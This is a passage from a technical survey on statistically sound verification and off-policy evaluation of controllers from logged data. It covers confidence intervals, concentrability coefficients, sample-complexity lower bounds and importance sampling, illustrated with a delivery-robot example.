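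| Wide | 99 / 9,900 | 1% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1% |

The narrow route has the lower estimated crash probability, but the wide route has the lower upper limit with both types of interval. Worst-case synthesis therefore returns the wide-route controller, with a verified crash probability of at most 1.2%. The log would need about 300 crash-free trips on the narrow route to bring that route's upper limit below 1.2%, and at its true crash rate the probability of such a record is 0.2%.

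Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated how many samples each method needs to learn every transition probability in a set of benchmark models to a given precision. Switching from Hoeffding to Clopper-Pearson reduced the number by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44, with an average of 1.28. These figures assume the hardest case, an observed frequency of one half. The reduction is much larger for frequencies near zero, where crash rates should be. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1,400 crash-free trips on the narrow route to match the limit that Clopper-Pearson gives after 100.

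Knowing the model's structure further reduces the data needed. An action with one possible outcome needs no interval, and an action with two needs only one. With several such shortcuts and a better interval, the average reduction in data rose to a factor of 1.75. An analyst who wants to check only one property can also ignore transitions that can't affect it. Meggendorfer and colleagues tested this on nine benchmark problems by comparing precision on data they had already collected, and found reductions ranging from a factor of 2 to a factor of 134. In a Pacman maze, their method bounded the crash probability with 99 samples at least as precisely as the standard method did with 1,560.

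Some popular intervals aren't safe to use at all. The textbook Wald interval is

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)},$$

where $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. If the log contains no crashes, its width is zero, and it certifies the narrow route as perfectly safe. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, list it among several methods that miss the true value more often than they should. The choice is less clear for the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend it alongside Clopper-Pearson, but Budde and colleagues report that its coverage can fall short when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. For crash rates, Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice.

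### Choosing a controller after seeing the data

A search for the lowest raw estimate tends to pick a route that was lucky in the log, especially when there are many routes. If twenty narrow routes each have a true crash rate of 2% and 100 recorded trips, there is a 94% chance that at least one shows no crashes.

Ordinary 95% limits don't solve this problem. For a single route with 100 crash-free trips, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is 2.95%. Suppose the wide route is closed and all twenty narrow routes have a true crash rate of 3%. Each route then has just under a 5% chance of a crash-free record, which would make its limit false. The chance that this happens on at least one route is 62%, and the algorithm would choose such a route because its limit is the lowest. The chosen limit would be too low by only a twentieth of a percentage point, but this would happen 62% of the time, when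 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

Intervals that hold for all transitions at once do solve it. If the true MDP lies inside the interval MDP, the worst-case figure is correct for every controller, including any that an algorithm finds by searching the same data. In symbols,

$$\Pr_D\big(\text{for all } \pi:\ x_\pi^{M^*}(s_0) \le \bar x_\pi(s_0)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\bar x_\pi$ is the worst-case crash probability of controller $\pi$. Because "for all $\pi$" stands inside the probability, it doesn't matter how many controllers the algorithm tried or how it chose among them. With twenty narrow routes and the wide one, each limit gets a 21st of the 5% budget. The limit for a crash-free narrow route rises from 3.6% to 5.9%, and the limit for the wide route from 1.2% to 1.3%. The algorithm still chooses the wide route.

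Offline reinforcement learning uses the same idea, called pessimism. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates it with a choice among options whose rewards are unknown. The learner computes an interval for each option's reward and picks the option with the highest lower limit. This works on any dataset because a poorly recorded option gets a low limit and is not picked.

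An analyst can also split the log, using one half to search for a controller and the other to verify it. Because the analyst didn't use the second half to choose the controller, its confidence intervals need to cover only the transitions that controller uses. But each half has fewer samples than the full log, which makes the intervals wider. For a narrow route with 50 crash-free trips in the second half, the upper limit on the crash probability would be 5.8%, even if the whole 5% error allowance were allotted to that route.

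### When the number of visits is random

Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance, but the number of times a given state-action pair appears in a log is random. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies runs that can end at any step. If such a run visits a pair at least once, its total number of visits to that pair follows a geometric distribution, because the run has the same probability of returning after each visit.

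The limit is still valid when the number of trips down a route is random, as long as that number is unrelated to their outcomes. The delivery robot's logging policy sends 1% of trips down the narrow route regardless of earlier outcomes. Given that there were 100 of these trips, their outcomes are still 100 independent draws, so the limit of 3.6% holds.

An upper limit on the crash rate can be wrong more often than stated if outcomes influence how many trips are logged. Suppose an operator stops using the narrow route after 100 trips if none ended in a crash, and otherwise continues to 200. An analyst then computes a 97.5% upper limit as if the number of trips had been fixed in advance. If the true crash rate is 3.65%, it exceeds this limit with probability 3.9%, instead of at most 2.5%. The same error occurs when an analyst checks the data repeatedly and stops when the result looks good,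 but here the operator introduced it before the analyst saw the data. In tasks with many steps, it can occur without an operator, because the outcome of one visit to a state helps determine whether the run returns to that state.

A crude remedy is to divide the allowed error probability again, over every count that could have occurred. With 10,000 possible counts, the narrow route's upper limit rises from 3.6% to 12.1%. Confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once, give tighter limits.

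Li and colleagues fix the count by randomly splitting the runs into two halves. They use the visit counts in one half to calculate a number of visits that the other half will very probably contain, then draw exactly that many transitions from the other half. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses the same method to obtain independent transitions from correlated runs. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) keeps a set number of first visits to each pair and returns the original policy if any pair has too few. Splitting also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer usable trips. With only 50, all crash-free, the narrow route's limit would be about 7%.

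### Unvisited actions, unseen states and unseen transitions

If the log never contains an action in a given state, Schnitzer and colleagues give each possible successor state a probability interval from 0 to 1. Under robust value iteration, the action then always leads to the worst of these states. If the robot had never taken the narrow route, the controller that takes it would have a worst-case crash probability of 100%. This bound is uninformative, but it can't understate the risk, whereas the placeholder conventions for unrecorded actions can.

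A state that never appears in the log has no recorded actions, so the analyst has to treat it as a crash unless the known structure of the model rules out any path from it to $T$. The bound can still be useful if the controller seldom reaches unseen states. If the worst-case probability of ever entering one is 1%, unseen states add at most one percentage point to the controller's risk.

Kueffner and colleagues point out that the analyst also has to know which actions are available, since a single unrecorded action can change the best value any controller could achieve. A missing action therefore matters for claims about the optimal controller, but it doesn't affect the bound for a given controller that never takes it.

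Unseen transitions are harder to handle because a log with thousands of visits to a pair may still lack one of its possible outcomes. In the grey-box case, the analyst knows the outcome is possible and gives it an interval like any other. Galesloot and colleagues make this assumption when they build an interval MDP from a fixed log to decide which actions to forbid. They also keep every lower limit above a small positive number so that no known transition disappears from the model. That number must be smaller than any true transition probability, or an interval could exclude the true value.

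In the black-box case the analyst knows only $p_{\min}$, the lower limit on any positive transition probability. Kueffner and colleagues describe a test for this case that adds up the lower confidence limits on the probabilities of all the successors seen so far. Once the sum reaches $1-p_{\min}$, too little probability remains for another successor, and the list is complete with the stated confidence. For example, if $p_{\min}$ is 1% and all 100 trips on the narrow route ended in arrival, the lower limit for arriving is 96.4% at 97.5% confidence. This is below 99%, so the analyst can't yet rule out that crashes are possible there. Ruling them out would take about 370 trips without a crash, or about 3.7 million if $p_{\min}$ were one in a million.

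Without known structure or a $p_{\min}$, no amount of data can exclude an unseen transition. The interval method accounts for this if the analyst has a complete list of states and gives every unseen successor an interval that starts at zero. For the robot with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step, a log of 10,000 steps without a crash gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.03% on the chance of a crash per step. From this limit, robust value iteration computes an upper bound of 3% on the chance of a crash in the next 100 steps. For a run without a time limit, the bound is 100%, so the log supports no guarantee.

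### Wide bounds and false bounds

If the analyst follows all these rules, poor coverage makes a bound wide but doesn't make it false more often than the error budget allows. Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 runs of a simulated Mars rover under a policy that chose actions at random, then used the data to try to certify the optimal controller. In a model with about 192,000 states, the standard intervals placed the probability that this controller meets its specification between 0 and 0.797, too wide a range to tell whether it would almost always fail or succeed fairly reliably.

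The rover's transition probabilities all depend on six unknown parameters, such as the reliability of a communication channel. Schnitzer and colleagues' own method uses the known formulas linking the probabilities to these parameters, so every observation of a channel helps to estimate every transition that depends on it. From the same runs, this narrowed the range to 0.488–0.515. The method can also tighten the interval for a transition whose formula never appeared in the data.

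These extra assumptions can also make a bound false. If the formulas are wrong, for example because one channel is less reliable at night, the narrow range may exclude the true value. Schnitzer and colleagues' method can detect some wrong formulas by checking whether any parameter values are consistent with all the intervals. If the formulas are correct, this check fails with probability at most $\delta$. But wrong formulas can pass it when the intervals are wide. A bound can also be false because a transition is missing or two different situations are recorded as one state, and a model without shared parameters has no such check.

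Learned models that generalize beyond the data carry a similar risk. A neural network trained on the log will predict a crash rate for the narrow route even if no robot ever took it. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) warns that such models extrapolate where the data are thin. It proposes optimizing against the worst case in a set of plausible models, but this gives a guarantee only if the set contains the true model. Intervals built from counts provably contain it with high probability, but a set built around a network's predictions needs a separate argument.

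Even correct intervals apply only to the environment that produced the log. The verified limit of 1.2% would be false after the new shelf raised the crash rate on the wide route to 5%.

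## How much of the new controller's behaviour must the log cover?

In a model with few states, the amount of data needed for a useful worst-case bound depends mainly on the concentrability coefficient. In very large models, a low coefficient isn't enough. In tasks that run indefinitely, a log can cover a controller's usual behaviour perfectly and still miss the states that determine the outcome.

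### From error on the log to error in service

Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the new controller's occupancy of a state-action pair and $d^D(s,a)$ for the pair's expected share of the log. In symbols, the controller's concentrability coefficient is

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

A pair that neither policy visits counts as 0, and a pair that only the new controller visits makes the coefficient infinite. For a set $\Pi$ of policies, the coefficient is the largest $C_\pi$ over the policies in the set. For the delivery robot's narrow-route controller, $C_\pi = 1/0.01 = 100$.

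The coefficient turns the model's average error on the log into a limit on its average error under the new controller. Let $\eta(s,a)$ be the total variation error of the learned model for a pair. Because $\eta$ is never negative,

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\eta(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\; d^D(s,a)\,\eta(s,a) \;\le\; C_\pi \sum_{s,a} d^D(s,a)\,\eta(s,a).$$

This step is called a change of measure. The value-difference identity bounds the error in the crash probability by the left-hand side times the expected number of steps in a run. The robot's learned model is exact on the wide route and wrong by two percentage points on the narrow one, so its average error on the log is $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$ points. An engineer who tested it on more data from the same logging policy would think it excellent. Multiplying this average error by 100 gives two points, which is the actual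 error in the new controller's crash probability.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* supplies the statistical half of the argument. Suppose the true model belongs to a known set $\mathcal P$ of candidates, and the analyst picks the candidate that makes the log most likely. With $n$ recorded transitions, the average squared error on the log is then of the order $\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/n$. The change of measure also works for squared errors, so the average error under the new controller is at most of the order

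$$\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

To keep the same accuracy, the log has to grow in proportion to $C_\pi$. For the narrow-route controller, the 10,000 recorded trips are equivalent to $10{,}000/100 = 100$ trips, the number that took that route.

In general, no method can avoid this data requirement. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two environments that differ only in whether the state-action pair with the largest ratio leads to a good or a bad outcome. A method can distinguish them only if the log contains that pair, which appears on average once in every $1/d^D(s,a)$ transitions. This number is at least $C_\pi$. The argument requires the controller to visit the pair often enough for the difference to matter.

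### Covering one policy or all of them

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace concentrability to work by Rémi Munos in 2003. The early theory dealt with methods such as fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of each action by repeated regression on the log and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. Which policy comes out depends on chance errors in the data, so nobody can say beforehand which policy the log has to cover. The theory therefore required coverage of every policy that the method might return. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* puts the number of transitions sufficient to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy at the order of

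$$\frac{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C_\pi \,\log(|\mathcal F|\,|\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate value functions. This rate also depends on Bellman completeness, which means that calculating one step ahead from any function in $\mathcal F$ must give another function in $\mathcal F$. Adding a function to the set can break the condition, so a richer set may be worse.

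Covering every policy can be impossible in practice. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang gave an example in 2019 in which each choice leads to a new branch of a tree. After 20 two-way choices, the tree has about a million end points, each reached by a different policy. No matter how the engineers collect the log, at least one end point gets no more than a millionth of the records for the last step, so the coefficient for all policies is at least a million.

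Later work requires the log to cover only one good policy, and the algorithm doesn't need that policy as an input. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) credits this advance to papers on pessimism, including one by Rashidinejad and co-authors. The rate has the same form as above, with the coefficient of that one policy in place of the maximum.

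The proof takes one line. Let $\bar x_\pi$ be an upper limit on the crash probability $x_\pi$ that holds for all policies at once, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the lowest limit. For any other policy $\pi_c$,

$$x_{\hat\pi} \le \bar x_{\hat\pi} \le \bar x_{\pi_c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{\hat\pi} - x_{\pi_c} \le \bar x_{\pi_c} - x_{\pi_c}.$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the limit overstates the risk of $\pi_c$. It is small if the log covers $\pi_c$ well, and the log's coverage of all the other policies doesn't enter into it. In the two-route log, the wide route has a limit of 1.2% and a true crash rate of 1%. The pessimistic choice is therefore at most 0.2 points more dangerous than the wide route, even if the warehouse has other routes that the robot barely tried. (More routes would raise the limit slightly, because they share the error budget.)

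This result applies when the algorithm can choose the controller, so it doesn't help a team that has already chosen the narrow-route controller, whose verified limit is still 3.6%.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a pessimistic method that doesn't require knowing $C_\pi$. It keeps every candidate model that fits the log almost as well as the best one, then judges each policy by the model in which it performs worst, much as robust value iteration does with an interval MDP. A more obvious method is to estimate each policy's performance and subtract an error term that grows with $C_\pi$, but this requires knowing $C_\pi$.

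### Other measures of coverage

The density ratio compares how often two policies visit a state-action pair. It ignores any structure that makes data about one state informative about another, and it is too weak a condition for some algorithms. The table lists several proposed alternatives, each with an example where it differs from the density ratio.

| Measure | Example | Density ratio | This measure |
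|---|---|---|---|
| Pushforward concentrability | The log comes from the controller itself, and one step in 1,000 is in a service bay | 1 | At least 1,000 |
| Coverability | The delivery robot's two routes | 100 | 2 |
| Feature coverage | Loads of 0 and 10 kg in the log, 5 kg in service | Infinite | 1 |
| Model-based coverage | Two corridors with the same unknown chance of slipping, only one of them in the log | Infinite | 1 |

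Pushforward concentrability requires $P(s' \mid s,a)/d^D(s')$ to stay below a constant for every transition, where $d^D(s')$ is the share of the log spent in state $s'$. If a step from the doorway always takes the robot into the service bay, and the bay makes up 0.001 of the log, the ratio is 1,000. The condition is demanding, but according to Foster and colleagues, Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that when it holds, a learner can rely on realizability instead of Bellman completeness. Realizability means that the set of candidate value functions contains the correct one.

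Coverability is the coefficient for all policies under the best data distribution that anyone could collect, so it depends on the environment and not on a particular log. A log with equal numbers of trips on the two routes would have a coefficient of 2, so the robot's 100 results from the logging policy, and the operator could fix it. In Chen and Jiang's tree, coverability is about a million, and no logging policy would help. Low coverability doesn't guarantee easy learning. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) constructs a setting in which coverability is constant, but a learner that works only with a set of candidate policies needs a number of samples exponential in the length of the task, even if it can reset the environment. Methods that learn value functions, however, can take advantage of low coverability.

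Feature coverage applies if the transition probabilities are linear in some known features $\phi(s,a)$. One version of it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]^\top\, \Sigma_D^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi], \qquad \Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_D[\phi\phi^\top],$$

where the subscripts mean averages under the new controller and on the log. Suppose the chance that a robot tips over rises linearly with its load, half the recorded trips were empty and half carried 10 kg. With features $(1, \text{load})$, a controller that always carries 5 kg has a feature coverage of 1, as good as if the log came from that controller, although the log has no trip with 5 kg. For a load of 20 kg the value is 10, because extrapolation magnifies the errors. Both numbers depend on the assumption of linearity, which a log with only two loads can't test.

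A linear value function alone isn't enough. Foster and colleagues cite a two-state example by Amortila and co-authors in which the log covers all the features, yet even infinite data don't determine an optimal policy.

Model-based coverage compares a candidate model's squared error under the new controller with its squared error on the log, and takes the largest ratio over all candidates. If we assume two corridors have the same chance of slipping, a model that is wrong about the unrecorded corridor is equally wrong about the recorded one, so the error will show up in the logged data. Schnitzer and colleagues' bounds for the simulated Mars rover narrowed for the same reason. Like feature coverage, model-based coverage relies on an assumption about parts of the environment that the log doesn't contain.

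### Lower bounds for large state spaces

Learning a full model of an environment with millions of states takes a lot of data, so many methods learn only a value function, from a small set of candidates. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that a bounded concentrability coefficient and realizability aren't enough for this approach to work, and Foster and colleagues later proved the conjecture.

The example has one real decision, at the start. One action gives a reward of 3/8 per step forever (ignoring discounting). The other leads to a random "planted" state, one of many intermediate states. From there the run moves either to state X, with a reward of 1 per step, or to state Y, with a reward of 0. The log also contains intermediate states that no policy can reach from the start. These lead to Y or to a state Z, whose reward never appears in the log. The learner must determine which of two worlds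 it is in.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of X from a random intermediate state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Chance of Z from a random intermediate state | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Average reward per step of the second action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

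The second action is wrong in world A and right in world B, but a single recorded transition from a random intermediate state looks the same in both. Only repeated visits to the same state help distinguish the worlds, because a state that has led to X once will do so again with probability 1/4 in world A and 1/2 in world B. Such repeats are rare if there are many more states than records. So even though the coefficient is at most 16 for all policies and the learner chooses between only two value functions, the amount of data any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

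The obstacle is excess coverage. If the log contained only reachable states, the learner could count how often they lead to X. Irrelevant records distort this count, and the learner has no way to identify and delete them. A log from a real controller can't contain unreachable states, but it can contain many states that the new controller would almost never visit. For data from a mixture of policies, Foster and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, in which the data needed grow either with a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coefficient or the effective length of the task.

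These results rule out a general shortcut in which a good value-function approximator makes the number of states irrelevant. Environments without randomness are an exception, because concentrability and realizability are enough there. The results are consistent with verification using a small model, where count-based intervals already require separate data for each state. They are also consistent with the rate for learning a model from a set $\mathcal P$. In the example, $\mathcal P$ has to include every possible choice of planted states, so $\log|\mathcal P|$ grows in proportion to the number of planted states.

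Complete runs contain more information than separate transitions, but Jia and colleagues proved that they still don't solve the problem, at least for evaluating a given policy, which is also the task in verification. In their examples, the learner has complete runs of $H$ steps from one logging policy, and there are two actions and two candidate value functions. The concentrability coefficient grows only as $H^3$, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially in $H$.

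This happens because the learner has to merge states. If every candidate function gives two states the same value, and each state appears in the log at most once, the learner has no basis for treating them differently. Merging changes the apparent dynamics. In one example, the policy under evaluation leaves a pair of states by the third step. After merging, it appears to stay there with probability close to 1 at every step, while the logging policy leaves about half the time. The coefficient in the merged model determines how much data is needed, and it grows exponentially.

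To show that complete runs don't help, Jia and colleagues add many extra steps between the original steps of the task. In each extra step, the logging policy randomly either leaves the state unchanged or replaces it with one drawn from the log's own distribution. After enough extra steps, the state almost certainly no longer depends on earlier states, so a complete run contains hardly more information than unconnected transitions.

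Complete runs do help under a stronger assumption. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that the action values of every policy, not just the one being evaluated, are linear in $d$ known features. The number of runs needed to learn a near-optimal policy is then polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the concentrability coefficient, and doesn't depend on the number of states. This is impossible with separate transitions. The proof replaces the environment with a simpler one that skips certain states, and a complete run shows what happens across a skip. Cutting traces into transitions loses nothing in a small model whose states record everything relevant, but a team that approximates values in a large model should keep its traces whole.

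### States visited only in passing

Some controllers run indefinitely, and their designers care about long-run average performance. Zurek and colleagues proved that in this setting, no amount of data from a good controller's steady state, the states where it spends its time in the long run, is enough by itself.

Their simplest example has two states, which one can picture as a robot working in a hall (reward 1 per step) or sitting idle in a storeroom (reward 0). In each state it can choose "stay", which always works, or "leave", which rarely does. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability $1/m$ in the hall and $1/T$ in the storeroom, where $m$ is much larger than $T$. The best controller stays in the hall and leaves the storeroom, so its steady state is entirely in the hall. Suppose the log has $m$ samples of each action in the hall and $T$ samples of each in the storeroom. There is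 about a 14% chance that it contains no successful departure from either state. "Stay" and "leave" then look identical in both states, and a learner that has to guess may choose to leave the hall and stay in the storeroom. That controller eventually enters the storeroom and never leaves, so its long-run average reward is 0 instead of 1.

Increasing $m$ adds data on the hall but doesn't remove the problem. The learner still can't rule out a tiny chance of leaving the hall, and over unlimited time any such chance means that it will leave. The log lacks information on how to get back. The general theorem also covers learners that choose at random, by adding more copies of "stay" in the storeroom.

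However, the amount of extra data needed is limited. Let $T$ now be the expected time the best policy takes to reach a suitably chosen central state from the worst starting point. For each state $s$, Zurek and colleagues require about $m\,\mu(s) + T^2$ samples of the best policy's action, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\mu(s)$ is the long-run share of time this policy spends in $s$. If the policy visits $s$ only in passing, $\mu(s)$ is zero and the requirement is about $T^2$ samples. Once the log has these samples, the loss in average reward falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. About $T$ samples in each state visited only in passing can be too few, so the true requirement for these states lies between $T$ and $T^2$.

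Zurek and colleagues don't discuss reachability, but their result suggests that steady-state coverage is the wrong criterion for it. In a reachability problem, each robot eventually arrives or crashes, so it only passes through the states in which the outcome is still open. A log containing only robots that had already arrived or crashed would cover the steady state perfectly but contain no data on how they got there. The relevant occupancy is the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends.

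Rarely visited states matter more in longer tasks. Suppose a robot strays from its usual area with probability 0.001 per step, and the log has no data from outside that area. On a trip of 100 steps, the chance of straying is 9.5%, so the missing data can change the crash probability by at most 9.5 points. On a patrol of 10,000 steps, the chance is over 99.99%, and the crash probability may depend almost entirely on what happens outside the logged area. A team that logs mostly smooth operation therefore has little evidence about long patrols, even if its log is enormous. Recordings of recoveries from unusual states would help more than further hours of routine operation.

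### Checking coverage before deployment

Computing the optimal policy's coefficient requires knowing that policy. The analyst knows a candidate controller, but its occupancy depends on the true transition probabilities, which the analyst is trying to estimate. The two-route example is unusually easy because the only decision comes at the start.

An analyst could compute the controller's occupancy in the learned model and compare it with the counts in the log, but this check is weakest where coverage is poor. Suppose 2% of trips on the narrow route pass through a ditch, but by chance none of the 100 recorded trips did. The new controller then never enters the ditch in the learned model. The estimated ratio there is 0/0, which is treated as 0, so the analyst sees no problem.

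Interval MDPs allow a safer check. The analyst takes every state-action pair with fewer than, say, 50 records as the target set. Robust value iteration then gives an upper limit on the probability that the controller ever reaches one of these pairs. If the analyst knows that the ditch exists, the limit in this example is 3.6% at 97.5% confidence, since none of 100 trips entered it. This check needs no extra error budget, because it uses the same intervals as the crash bound. If the limit is high, the team can't tell from the log whether the controller is safe or dangerous.

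### A bound for software agents

The same reasoning appears in recent work on AI agents that operate phones and websites by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. Developers often test such an agent on recorded demonstrations by counting how often it picks the demonstrated action. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, ask what this score implies about completing whole tasks. For tasks of at most $H$ steps, they prove that the agent's success probability $J(\pi)$ satisfies

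$$J(\pi) \ge 1 - H\, C(\pi)\,\big(1 - M - \bar\eta\big).$$

$M$ is the agent's average probability of choosing the demonstrated action on recorded states, and $\bar\eta$ is its average probability of choosing a different action that would also have worked. The expression in brackets is therefore the rate of wrong actions on the log. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest value, over all steps and states, of the agent's chance of being in a state at that step divided by the state's share of the log. The proof assumes that a task fails only if the agent takes at least one wrong action. It adds up the chance of a wrong action at each step, then uses a change of measure to replace the agent's states with the recorded ones.

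With ten steps and wrong actions 1% of the time, the bound guarantees success in 80% of tasks if the coefficient is 2, but guarantees nothing if it is 10. A coefficient of 10 can easily arise, because the formula compares each step with the pooled log. If every ten-step task begins on the same home screen and never returns there, that screen makes up a tenth of the log but all of the first steps. The coefficient is then at least 10, even for an agent that behaves just like the demonstrators. Averaging the agent's state frequencies over the ten steps before taking the ratio would avoid this inflation.

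The theorem also requires that the agent never enter a state missing from the demonstrations. This is a strong condition because a state includes the history of the task so far. Developers also can't determine $\bar\eta$ from the log, because the log records only one acceptable action per state.

Yang and colleagues keep the agent near the recorded behaviour by penalizing departures from a reference policy trained on the demonstrations. They measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If it is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, then

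$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\rho$ is the smallest share of the log that any recorded state has. Their set of demonstrations has 81,000 steps. If each were a different state, $\rho$ would be 1/81,000, and for $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the second term would be about 115,000. At that size the formula can't certify any success rate, although in their experiments the penalty did make scores on recorded data a better predictor of success in live tasks.

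## Can old logs test the new controller without a model?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a controller would perform from runs that another policy produced. Its basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new controller would have been likely to produce and less to the others. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities, so it avoids some assumptions behind the model-based bounds, but it can need an enormous log for long tasks.

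### Reweighting the recorded runs

Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ enters the bad states $T$ and 0 otherwise. Under controller $\pi$, a run from $s_0$ has probability

$$\Pr_\pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Under the logging policy $\pi_D$, the same run has the same transition probabilities, so they cancel in the ratio:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi_D}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

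The crash probability $x_\pi(s_0)$ is the sum of $\Pr_\pi(\tau)\,Z(\tau)$ over all runs, which equals the sum of $\Pr_{\pi_D}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,Z(\tau)$. That is an average over runs of the logging policy, so $n$ recorded runs give the estimate

$$\hat x_{\text{IS}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n w(\tau_i)\, Z(\tau_i).$$

The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy has a positive chance of taking every action the controller might take, in every state the controller can reach. Unbiased means that the estimate's average over many possible logs is the true crash probability. If this support condition fails, some of the controller's runs can never appear in the log. The estimate leaves out crashes in those runs, so it is too low on average.

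For the delivery robot's narrow-route controller, each narrow trip has a weight of $1/0.01 = 100$ and each wide trip a weight of 0. If the log of 10,000 trips had two crashes on the narrow route, the estimated crash rate would be $2 \times 100/10{,}000 = 2\%$. The actual log has no crashes on that route, so the estimate is 0%, the same wrong answer the raw-frequency model gave.

To use importance sampling, the analyst has to know the logging policy's action probabilities, which may be on file for a program but have to be estimated for a human. However, the recorded state doesn't have to include everything that influences the next state. If crashes depend on a wet floor that the log omits, importance sampling still works, provided that the logging policy didn't react to the wet floor.

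### One run in a million

Suppose a system has one state and two actions. The logging policy picks each action with probability 1/2, and the new controller always picks the first. A 20-step run matches the controller at every step with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A matching run has a weight of about a million, and any other run has a weight of zero. A log of 10,000 such runs has a 99% chance of containing no match.

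Yet the state-level ratio is only 2, because the controller always uses an action that the logging policy uses half the time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* uses this system to illustrate the "curse of horizon". If no action is more than $C_A$ times as likely under the controller as under the logging policy, the error of importance sampling over $H$ steps is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_A^{\,H} \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

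With $H = 20$, a ratio of 2 makes $C_A^H$ about a million, but a ratio of 1.05 makes it only 2.7. Importance sampling therefore suits controllers that differ only slightly from the logging policy at each step.

Suppose the first action causes a crash with probability 0.001 per step and the second never does. The controller's risk over 20 steps is then 2%. In 10,000 runs, the log contains about 100,000 uses of the first action and 100 crashes, so an estimate from a learned model would fall between about 1.6% and 2.4%. Importance sampling can use a crash only if every earlier action in that run also matched the controller's. About ten crashes qualify, nearly all from the first few steps. Steps 11 to 20 account for half the risk, but there is a 99% chance that the log contains no usable crash from those steps. If it does contain one, that crash adds at least 20 percentage points to the estimate.

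Importance sampling treats each sequence of actions separately, so the log must cover whole runs. A learned model combines all visits to the same state, whatever came before them, so the log only has to cover state-action pairs. This works only if the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next.

### Lower variance at a price

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. Suppose the robot's log happened to contain 120 narrow trips with two crashes. The ordinary estimate would still be 2%, but the weighted one would be 2/120, or 1.7%, the crash rate on those trips. The weighted estimate always lies between 0% and 100%. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. If only one run matches, the estimate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that run ended in a crash.

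Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights only to correct it. Let $\hat q(s,a)$ be the model's crash probability after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat x(s)$ its average over the controller's actions. For runs that end in arrival or a crash, each run contributes

$$\hat x(s_0) + \sum_t w_t\,\big[\hat x(s_{t+1}) - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $w_t$ is the product of the action ratios up to step $t$. If the model predicts a 1% crash rate on the narrow route and two of the 100 recorded trips crashed, the correction adds one point and the estimate is 2%. The estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right, provided that the analyst built the model from separate data. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method and often obtained squared errors that were orders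 of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. But a good model does most of the work. Where few runs match, there is little to correct a bad one.

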